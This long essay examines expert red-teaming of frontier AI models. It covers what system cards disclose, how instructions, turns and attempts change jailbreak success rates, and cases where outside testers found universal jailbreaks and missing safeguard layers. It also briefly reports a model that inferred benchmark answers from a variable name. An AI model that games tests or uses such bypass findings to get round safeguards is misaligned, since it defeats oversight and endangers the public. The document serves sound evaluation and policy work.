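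Five biologists in one exercise cannot be compared with 74 hours in another. Even if both developers reported expert-hours, the hours would not be equivalent. In an hour, a security tester can make dozens of attempts and let software check them, while a virologist may work on a single answer, checking whether a plausible number in it is wrong by a factor of ten. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found errors of that size, and people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors than people who did not. A fair comparison would have to account for the hazard, the testers' experience, their tools and the type of task as well as the hours.

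### Amazon names its contractors

Despite the gaps in the table, Amazon is unusually open about its outside testing. It names four organisations and describes the task and method of each. Deloitte's team, formerly the firm Gryphon Scientific, asked the model 30 questions to see whether it could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The team judged the answers for accuracy and usefulness, then probed further where an answer looked concerning. The Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran two exercises by hand as well as automated tests, three of which used a set of 39 hazardous chemicals. Nemesys ran further studies in addition to its planning exercise. ActiveFence wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories, in areas such as hate speech, extremism and political misinformation.

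If a developer names its contractor, outsiders can look up the contractor's record, ask it questions, and find out whether it has other business with the developer, which they can't do if the developer mentions only "external experts". But naming a contractor can also make an exercise look bigger than it was. Amazon describes ActiveFence as a team of more than 150 specialists. That appears to be the size of the organisation, but readers could mistake it for the number of people who tested Nova.

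Amazon chose these partners partly because they had done similar work for other AI developers. Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with Deloitte and two other organisations. OpenAI built one of its biology question sets with Gryphon Scientific. Both developers also use virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and a test of viral protein design from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics.

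This overlap matters for the legal question because companies that hire the same specialists will probably end up with similar tests even without a common protocol. The overlap could help establish what good practice is. But a blind spot at one contractor could also affect several developers at once, and each might take the others' results as confirmation. Readers can notice the overlap only where developers name their contractors.

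### Whether every developer does it

Nearly all leading developers have promised to carry out red-teaming, but this is weak evidence that they use specialists in the most serious hazards. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of reviewers graded seven companies, found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four were Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. One reviewer had very low confidence that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time, citing their low investment in outside evaluation.

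The same month, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded how well companies manage risk overall, judging largely from their published safety frameworks. It rated no company above "weak". Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent, and xAI lowest, at 18 percent. A company can carry out a good framework badly or a poor one well, so these scores do not measure the quality of any red team. Both sets of grades also predate the AI Act's duties for these models and every system card from 2026. They are good evidence that the practice was not universal in mid-2025, but fairly poor evidence of who does it now.

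"Substantive" is also the reviewers' judgement, and a company that did not meet that standard may still have done some testing. Companies that release models openly can still use expert red teams. Meta released its 2024 Llama 3 models with open weights, which anyone could download and modify, and its paper on them described a red team that included experts in cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning.

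Open release changes which test is more informative. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, watch for misuse and fix weaknesses after release. Once people have downloaded a model, they can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without the filters, and the developer cannot take it back. A test showing that experts failed to get past the refusals would then give little reassurance. It would be more important to test what experts can do with a helpful-only version, because in practice that is close to what the developer is releasing.

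### What the ratings leave out

Most of these exercises are supposed to show how much a model would add to what someone could already do. Critics often complain that red-teaming results in system cards usually lack a baseline from similar people doing the same task without the model.

Anthropic's planning exercises show the problem. Seven of the nine participants who tested Mythos 5.1 said they could not have completed the task without the model. For Mythos 5.2, in the results that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have done it within the 16 hours without the model. They may well be right, but they were estimating how they would have done in a situation they had not been in. Measuring performance both with and without the model would provide better evidence than these estimates.

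The graders for Mythos 5.2 also estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The increase suggests that the newer model helps more, but both figures are graders' guesses, and better submissions take longer to reproduce, so the figures reflect the quality of the work as well as the time the model saved.

Reviewers on the expert panels compare the model with a baseline they have to imagine. On Anthropic's scale, a 0 means that the model gave nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. Because Anthropic publishes the wording of the scale, readers can see that the biologists' median of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Having to imagine what a search would have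 found may partly explain why one chemist gave the model a 0 when two colleagues found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. With only three people on the panel, Anthropic cannot tell whether the chemist who gave the 0 was unusually strict, asked worse questions or worked on a harder problem. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card from April 2026, describes a chemistry panel of only two for an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

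The model's contribution is also hard to separate from the expert's. Experts judged most of the scenarios they developed with Mythos 5.1 to be largely feasible. Anthropic's science fellows, who had similar instructions, produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible. The experts' own knowledge probably made their scenarios more feasible, but measuring how much would require having the same experts work without the model.

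Testing an earlier version of the model adds another uncertainty. Anthropic based its judgement that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare expert talent partly on the model's hard-to-catch mistakes, lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement. Red-teamers saw several of these weaknesses in an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic acknowledges that the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version than in the finished model, though it saw some of them in the finished model too. If so, the exercise somewhat understated what the finished model could do, and therefore its risk. Anthropic restricted access to the more hazardous biology capabilities anyway, which limited the harm such an error could cause.

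Refusals cause a related problem for OpenAI. On a set of 60 biology questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 percent, below the threshold of 80. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90. The true figure is somewhere in between. OpenAI reports both scores and treats the higher one as a conservative upper bound. This was a benchmark, not a red-teaming exercise, but it shows how much a result can depend on a scoring choice that a short summary would omit.

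Developers can partly answer the complaint about baselines. A controlled trial needs more people and time than red-teaming, and many specialists are unwilling or unable to spend days on a task without the model being tested. A red team can quickly find out whether a model is far from dangerous. Anthropic sometimes skips its most demanding studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. OpenAI cites earlier trials in real laboratories alongside its red-teaming, and says that more of these trials could change its conclusion about biology. Amazon reports that Nemesys also ran uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, but gives no results.

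The argument is reasonable for an early search for problems. It is weaker when a developer uses the red team's ratings to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold, because that is a claim about how much difference the model makes. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 remained below its second biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have put the model above it. He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Setting the threshold before the exercise would make the decision easier to check.

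### Whether it is "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, is the best-known criticism of the whole practice. They reviewed recent industry cases and the research literature, and found that exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in their targets, testers, resources and use of the results. They accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively internally, but argued that treating it as a solution to every possible risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

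Some of that criticism still applies. When a developer announces that outside experts tested its model but omits how many there were or how long they spent, the announcement reassures people but gives them no way to check how thorough the testing was. The same announcement could describe two experts working for an afternoon or thirty working for a month.

But outside testing clearly led a developer to change its model in a recent case, so red-teaming is not only theatre. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of an OpenAI model that came out on 17 November. SecureBio received access on 26 October to several versions with different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards. Another had its refusal training but not the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology requests, so the testers could see whether the model would refuse on its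 own.

The early version of the model without filters rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of genetic orders, unlike earlier OpenAI models also tested without filters. SecureBio submitted its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after it got access. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every request on the task, and SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November.

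The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been refused even without the fix. The testers found that one of two layers of protection was missing, and they could find this only because OpenAI had let them switch off the other. If OpenAI had offered only the finished product, SecureBio would have seen a perfect score and reported no problem.

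The case supports expert testing more than free-form red-teaming. SecureBio found the weakness with a repeatable benchmark, which made it possible to compare the model with earlier ones and retest the updated version. Specialists were still needed to identify which requests mattered and judge how useful an answer would be. An expert who simply talked to the model might also have noticed the weakness, but would have had more trouble proving that it was new or that OpenAI had fixed it.

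Anthropic says that its outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions, although it runs most of its evaluations itself. Amazon says it used feedback from its contractors while it was still developing Nova. These statements are hard to verify because neither company describes what it would have done without the feedback. SecureBio's account is more persuasive because it describes the behaviour before and after, with dates, and because the tester published it rather than the developer.

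### What developers can safely publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A transcript in which an expert gets useful weapons advice from a model is dangerous in itself, and so is a description of how to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic published its August 2026 *Risk Report* in redacted form. The report's contents page lists the scope of redactions and transparency among the company's policy changes.

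Secrecy also protects the tests, because published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. OpenAI has kept the 60 questions mentioned above private partly for this reason, and has built several newer tests on unpublished laboratory data. Even small clues can spoil a test. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred from a variable name in the testing software that only one of the five options was correct. It disclosed this flaw without publishing the questions, and the disclosure makes its other results easier to trust.

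Neither reason applies to most of the empty cells in the table. An attacker would probably not benefit from learning that a company employed nine virologists for three weeks. The time spent might reveal a little about how much effort a safeguard can withstand, but Anthropic published that Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1. Testers may not want to be named publicly, especially if they work on weapons, but a developer can give their fields and years of experience instead.

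Developers can also choose tasks that are safer to describe. Because the planning exercise for Mythos 5.1 concerned the defence of a crop, Anthropic could publish the problem, the make-up of the teams, the time and the main results. The drawback is that skill at the defensive task may not predict skill at the harmful one. A developer could publish the results of such an exercise and give the results of more sensitive ones to a regulator.

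The same system card contains a good example of how to report an evaluator's access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. This was not expert red-teaming for misuse, but METR's statement includes many facts that are missing elsewhere. METR had direct API access for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible. It received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one Anthropic employee, and ran a few tests itself. It warned that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds. It also disclosed that it had relied on one other source of information, which it could not describe, and explained how it had used that source.

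## Controlled studies of how an exercise's design changes its results

The gaps in system cards would matter little if every reasonable exercise led to much the same result. Researchers can test this by changing one choice, such as the instructions, and holding everything else fixed. Few have done so, and their attackers were mostly AI models or people without specialist knowledge of the hazard.

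Bengio and colleagues write that a red team's findings can depend significantly on its composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. The studies they cite support some parts of this claim much better than others. The most thorough experiment examined instructions and came out nine months after their report.

### Changing only the instructions

Feffer and colleagues followed their review of 228 exercises and methods with a simulation. They took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for each of three harms (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For autonomy, the broadest version named only the general category,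 the middle version named violations of intellectual property, and the most specific version added the example of getting the model to produce a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*.

An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with an automated method. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks against five open-weight models, and 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attacker, the refinement method and the scoring model stayed the same throughout.

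The table shows how often attacks succeeded on average. The last column comes from a repeat of the test on a proprietary frontier model and gives the probability of seeing an effect at least that strong if the feature made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success, five open models | Did the researchers assign it? | Chance probability, frontier model alone |
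|---|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% | Yes | 0.047 |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | No | 0.328 |
| Examples | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% | No | 0.049 |
| Definitions of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% | No | 0.006 |

Instructions with examples succeeded about 1.5 times as often as those without. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may set off a refusal. Length was the strongest predictor in their statistical model. They think short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge and long ones supply useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

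The effect of detail differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail lowered success for physical harm and autonomy, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, success for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent with broad instructions to 5.3 percent with the most specific ones. Two organisations could both truthfully report that they had tested this model for physical harm, even if one's success rate was more than twice the other's.

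This does not mean that experts should get broad instructions, because the specific instructions called for different and often more serious content, which models tend to guard more closely. A success rate counts every answer equally, but a virologist may care more about one correct answer to the worst question than about a dozen answers to milder ones. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines harms of very different severity. One prompt that the attacker wrote under highly specific instructions asked only for a short poem about a hacker.

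The researchers also estimate that, across five open models that were about equally easy to attack, switching harms typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and switching models by about 1.31. When they added the frontier model, the typical difference between models rose to a factor of about 5.7. Instructions could therefore easily hide a difference between two similar models, but they are less likely to make a poorly defended model look like a well-defended one. The first problem is more relevant to regulators, who will mostly be comparing frontier models with each other.

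### Why the findings may not carry over to experts

The researchers assigned only the type of harm and the level of detail. They did not add examples to some instructions and remove them from others. Two of the five original texts contained examples and two contained definitions, so each comparison is between two texts and the other three, and the texts also differ in tone, length and intended audience. Anthropic's text, for instance, might have worked well for some reason other than its examples.

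The paper reports that its main findings held up with a frontier model, but its results were more mixed. When the frontier model was the only target, the effect of length, the strongest in the main study, was not detectable, and two of the other effects only just passed the usual threshold. In a separate run, a frontier model wrote the instructions and the attacks. Detail and length still mattered, but the effects of examples and definitions were uncertain after adjusting for other differences between the five texts. Both effects were clear without that adjustment, but it was meant to avoid mistaking a difference between texts for an effect of examples. Of the four features, only the level of detail had an effect that held up in every version of the analysis.

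A bigger limitation is that the attackers were AI models. Feffer and colleagues concede that some effect was almost certain because language models are so sensitive to wording. People may behave differently, and the paper cites earlier research in which expertise affected how people interpreted and questioned the framing of a task. A virologist can ask what a badly worded instruction means, or ignore it. But a virologist with only an afternoon might follow the instructions closely because there is no time to explore. The effect on experts could therefore be smaller or larger than on models.

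Only one of the five texts, Gray Swan's, came from an exercise for professionals in the hazard being tested, which was cybersecurity. None came from an exercise in biology, chemistry or nuclear security. Rewriting Gray Swan's text for other harms had odd results, such as leaving permission to restart machines in the version about self-harm. The simulation also left eight of the thirteen dimensions untested, including the testers' expertise and the time they had.

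Using AI attackers is still a sensible way to start, because nobody could afford to pay biologists to make 22,500 attempts. The results suggest which features of instructions would be worth testing on people, and Feffer and colleagues say they want their work to lead to such studies.

### Who attacks and who judges

Bengio and colleagues rely on *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) for both composition and instructions. In that study, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google model, trying to make it break rules such as those against hate speech. A program assembled each person's instructions from parts chosen at random, including the rule to break, how aggressive to be and which demographic group to target.

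Instructions to test for bias strongly influenced what people tested. About a quarter of the sampled conversations fell into a cluster on gender and racial bias, compared with about 4 percent in an earlier Anthropic exercise and 1 percent in one at the hacker conference DEF CON, where people had more freedom to choose what to test. Those two exercises also used different people and models, so the instructions were not the only difference. A red team that reports no problems in an area may have barely tested it.

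The study's controlled comparison was between testers who belonged to the demographic group their attacks targeted and an equal number who did not. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between their success rates.

Members of the targeted group did judge the conversations differently from outsiders. They decided that the model had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for outsiders: 30 percent in the text, 39 percent in a table, and 41 percent for both hate speech and stereotypes in that table's breakdown. The gap is therefore between 4 and 15 points. It was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

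Weidinger and colleagues treat experience of prejudice as a form of expertise, alongside professional training. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations in their own fields, but the study did not compare their judgements with those of lay people. The choice of judges would probably matter even more in virology, though the study did not test this. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that tightly structured instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise. Structuring exercises to make them easier to compare could therefore make the experts less useful.

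Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* for teams that combine technical staff, who look for weaknesses in the model, with policy experts, ethicists and domain specialists, who consider real-world consequences. Their argument draws on military and cybersecurity practice and is reasonable, but they did not test whether mixed teams find more problems. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise comes closest to such a test with real specialists, but it had too few teams to show how much specialists matter.

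### More turns, more attempts and more tools

The evidence on attack rounds comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), which compared experienced human red-teamers with six automated attacks on four defences, all built on the same small Llama model. Each person had up to 30 minutes to elicit one of 240 harmful behaviours and could take as many turns as they liked, while the automated attacks had only one turn. If someone succeeded only partly, or a reviewer rejected the result, another person could start again from scratch.

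On three of the defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, people succeeded 70.4 percent of the time, although an earlier paper had reported that automated attacks never worked against it. An organisation that ran only the automated tests would have badly overestimated how safe these defences were.

It is less clear why people did better, because they differed from the automated attacks in several ways at once. They could think, they had more turns, and sometimes more than one person tried. About 92 percent of their successes took more than one turn, but this doesn't show how often they could have succeeded with a single message. Li and colleagues suggest restricting people to one turn in a future experiment. They also warn against directly comparing the human and automated success rates.

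The second test is the most relevant experiment on expertise in a dangerous field, although its testers had no technical experience in that field, biosecurity. It used a model that had been through training meant to remove knowledge of biology that could be misused. The testers found the 30-minute limit too short, so Li and colleagues removed it and stopped after a total of 240 hours across 43 questions. The testers again did better than the automated attacks, by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than in any of the earlier tests. Li and colleagues suspect that specialist knowledge would have helped, but left that question for later work.

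The number of attempts affects the results, as does the number of turns. If an attack works one time in 20, a tester has a 5 percent chance of success with one attempt and a 64 percent chance of at least one success with 20. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

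In their experiment with 100 harmful prompts, changing how much randomness the model used left the average success rate on a single try mostly flat, except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how success was spread across the prompts. Suppose two models both have an average of 10 percent. For the first, ten prompts always work and ninety never do, so trying again finds nothing new. For the second, every prompt works one time in ten, so 20 tries at each will succeed at least once with about 88 of the 100. The second model is therefore far less safe against an attacker who keeps trying.

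The evidence on tools is the weakest. Bengio and colleagues cite two benchmarks for automated attacks, HarmBench (2024) and JailbreakBench. Both let researchers compare attack methods on a fixed set of harmful behaviours (510 in HarmBench), but neither has the same red team test the same model with and without tools. Tools probably matter, since a model that can search chemistry databases can do things that a model without that access cannot, but nobody has measured how much they change what a red team finds.

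### Whether the same exercise would give the same result twice

The most direct test of reproducibility would be to repeat an exercise with the same instructions, model and hours but a new, equally qualified team. None of these studies did that. Bengio and colleagues write that research has questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, citing the 2024 review that compared some of the practice to "security theater". That review documented inconsistent methods but did not repeat an exercise.

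The evidence about judges is better. Weidinger and colleagues found that agreement among their judges was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement was about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story with harmful stereotypes broke the rule. Two exercises could therefore produce identical conversations and still report different numbers of failures.

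*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) shows how much the success rate can depend on how ambiguous cases are counted. Twenty members of a stereotyped group each spent up to 45 minutes attacking language models. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63 percent if the ambiguous cases count as failures and 80 percent if they count as successes. That difference is larger than any average effect of instructions in the table above.

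The small number of attempts adds further uncertainty, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Even if every ambiguous case was a failure and the attempts were independent, 52 successes in 82 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 53 to 74 percent.

A result of zero is also less informative than it looks. When no attempt succeeds, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true success rate at three divided by the number of attempts. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 without finding a working attack by that model alone. If those had been independent attempts, the limit would be about one in 2,000. But many of the requests were probably steps in the same attack or variations on the same idea. More requests of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without testing any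 method the testers had not thought of.

### What a reader needs to know, and what nobody can rank yet

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates from different exercises can be compared only if they are accurate measurements of comparable things. The exercises need to define success the same way, cover a similar range of harmful goals, give attackers similar conditions and combine repeated attempts in the same way. The judge also has to apply the definition of success correctly.

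The experiments give fairly good reasons to disclose with any result which harm the instructions named and in how much detail, which model version and settings the testers used, how many turns and attempts they had, and who judged success and by what standard. Each of these can change the reported number or its meaning, even if the model is equally dangerous. Feffer and colleagues add that developers who cannot safely publish their instructions can describe the instructions' main features instead.

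Expertise, working hours, team size and access to tools also need disclosure, because nobody knows how much they matter and a reader cannot assume that they made no difference. The evidence is not good enough to rank them, so a developer with money for 50 more hours of testing cannot use it to decide whether to hire another virologist, give the current ones more time, or pay someone skilled at getting around the model's refusals to assist them. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned biologists, chemists or nuclear specialists to different versions of a red-teaming exercise.

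Suppose the bakery with the secret walnut cake wants to know whether to pay for pastry chefs or for more time. It plants a known weakness in its chat model and recruits 24 pastry chefs and 24 home cooks. Everyone gets the same instructions, but half the chefs and half the cooks get four hours while the rest get forty. The bakery then counts how many people in each of the four groups find the weakness. If nine of the twelve chefs with four hours find it and only three of the twelve cooks do, expertise probably helped. If seven chefs and five cooks find it, the bakery has learned very little about whether expertise helps.

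The experiment would take 1,056 hours of work, half of it by pastry chefs, compared with the 80 hours of biologists' time used in Anthropic's planning exercise for Mythos 5.1. A version with virologists would need two dozen of them, many for a full working week, and a harmless weakness for them to look for. These requirements may explain why nobody seems to have run that version.

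## What happens when different teams test the same model

There are no controlled experiments on specialists, but several teams often test the same model. A developer tests it, a government institute or contractor tests it again, and then the public starts using it. If a later team finds a flaw that was there all along, the earlier team's clean result was a false negative. These repeated tests are messy natural experiments, but they are probably the best evidence of how much expert red teams miss.

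### The chance of missing a flaw

Suppose specialists find a certain flaw on average once per 200 expert-hours. In any one hour of a specialist's work, the chance of finding the flaw is about 1 in 200 and the chance of missing it is 199 in 200. The team misses the flaw altogether only if it misses it in every hour, so the chance of that is 199/200 multiplied by itself once for each hour. This is very close to

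P = exp(−T/200)

where P is the chance of missing the flaw, T is the number of expert-hours, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets.

A team with 40 expert-hours has an 82 percent chance of missing the flaw. At 80 hours, the biologists' total in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, the chance is 67 percent. At 200 hours, the average time it takes to find the flaw, the chance is still 37 percent, and it doesn't fall to 5 percent until 600 hours.

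The figure of 200 is invented, and real figures vary widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described a model whose safeguards took about 5 hours to get past for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request.

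Suppose testers need an average of 5 hours to get past an older model's safeguards and 200 hours to get past a newer model's. In a 40-hour exercise, they would almost certainly succeed with the older model and probably fail with the newer one. A fixed number of hours therefore gives less assurance as safeguards improve.

The formula also assumes that every team finds the flaw at the same rate. Suppose instead that half of all teams would find it once per 100 hours, while the other half lack the necessary knowledge and would never find it. The average rate is still once per 200 hours, but a team chosen at random has a 50 percent chance of missing the flaw in 600 hours, because extra time doesn't help a team that lacks the knowledge. If two teams chosen independently get 300 hours each, the chance that both miss it is only 28 percent. This is a good reason to spend some of the budget on a second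 team, provided that team knows different things from the first.

### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams test a model separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither team found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, of which 4 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the flaws that the first team missed, its 10 should be about a third of the total, so there should be about 30. In symbols:

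N ≈ a × b / c

Here N is the estimated total, a and b are the numbers of flaws each team found, and c is the number both found. Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 flaws, which leaves about 12 of the estimated 30 that nobody has found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more shared flaw would lower the total to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40.

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to look in the same places. Suppose the model has 30 flaws, but both teams worked from the same instructions and so found 8 of the same flaws instead of 4. The formula then gives a total of 15. The teams know of 14, so they would conclude that one flaw was left when there were 16. Recruiting both teams from the same university department or contractor could have a similar effect, because people with the same training often try the same things. Even unrelated teams will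 tend to find the same easy flaws, which also lowers the estimate. Conversely, if one team concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high, or impossible to calculate if there is no overlap.

The method also requires agreement on what counts as one flaw. CSET (2024) described a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON where participants all tested the same model. There was no standard definition of a flaw, so the organisers defined one as behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation. Participants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad answers, and judges assessed every report by hand over the weekend. Without such rules, if ten prompts exploit the same weakness, one team might report ten flaws and another might report one.

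Developers don't usually publish the counts needed to use the formula. In several of the cases below, the formula wouldn't work even with those counts, because the developer fixed each problem before the next round of testing. The next team could not find those flaws again, so a lack of overlap between the teams' findings would not show how many flaws were left.

### What a clean result rules out

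The limit of about one in 2,000 for Trajectory Labs' requests comes from a rule of thumb that assumes attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n. A team that fails 300 times can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 percent, since a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one success.

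Expert red-teamers use each failure to decide what to try next, so their attempts are not independent. Their 300 attempts might be variations on only four ideas. If each idea either works or doesn't, the team has effectively made four attempts, and four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 53 percent per idea. The experts also improve with practice, so someone who has spent a week learning how the filters react may have a much better chance on the 301st attempt than on the first.

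*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to make the two models comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted nearly all the attacks that followed a fixed pattern, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. This is only indirect evidence about human attackers, but human experts can change their approach at least as freely as programs can. Even a long run of failures with a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence about what an expert could do.

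### Six second tests

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without redesign. The table below covers six cases in which an outside team and the developer tested the same model. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The model's developer published the main account in every case. The 2025 cases come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The 2026 cases come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

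| What the team tested | Outside team | Time | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, product security (2025) | CAISI | Hours not stated; work took place in July | Early access, then the released product | Two new vulnerabilities |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology safeguards (2025) | AISI | May to August; hours not stated | Helpful-only versions, prototype safeguards, the safety monitor's reasoning | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
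| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, safeguards (2025) | CAISI and AISI | Not stated | Versions from unprotected to fully protected, design documents, live filter scores | A range of vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6, cyber safeguards (2026) | AISI | Several rounds; total hours not stated | The safety monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live filter results | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
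| Fable 5, cyber safeguards (2026) | Amazon researchers | Not stated; report reached the government within three days of release | Not stated | A bypass of disputed severity |
| Mythos 5, hacking ability (2026) | AISI | Not stated | Early versions of the model | Broad agreement with Anthropic |

GPT-5.6 is the most striking case because OpenAI had tested it so heavily. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak initially let the model complete 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, but none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before it launched the model. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within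 hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

Better access probably does not explain much of AISI's success. The private teams could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the filters had classified a request. AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies as well, which may have helped a little. But OpenAI does not report how many people either group used, or whether AISI attacked a version that already included the fixes for the private teams' findings. Some of AISI's findings may overlap with those of the private teams.

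OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. That is more worrying than any single finding because, if a capable team needs only hours to find a new jailbreak, fixing every known one won't stop the next team.

The 2025 tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards were more encouraging. AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each set of findings. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal attack and set off many warnings while doing so. OpenAI would probably have noticed and eventually banned a real attacker who did the same, but it had switched off bans for AISI. OpenAI said some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find without AISI's access and expertise.

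These safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in other exercises. By the first formula, that much testing would almost certainly catch a flaw that takes 200 hours to find. The comparison is imperfect because some of AISI's findings may predate much of the other testing. Still, more than a dozen further reports suggest that hours from different teams are not interchangeable.

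CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows how easily even a good team can get a false negative. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its experts first concluded that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. If they had stopped there, CAISI would have reported two harmless flaws. Further work, drawing on both conventional computer security and AI expertise, produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

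In the Claude case, government testers could develop an attack against an unprotected version of the model and adapt it to versions with progressively stronger safeguards. One universal jailbreak they found this way led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. The testers found some weaknesses before release and others afterwards. Outside testing with the right access also helped in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, where SecureBio found a missing layer of protection in four days.

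### Public contests and bounties

Public testing involves many more people than an expert team, but the participants usually have less access to the model. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, described a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which participants tried to take control of AI agents. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

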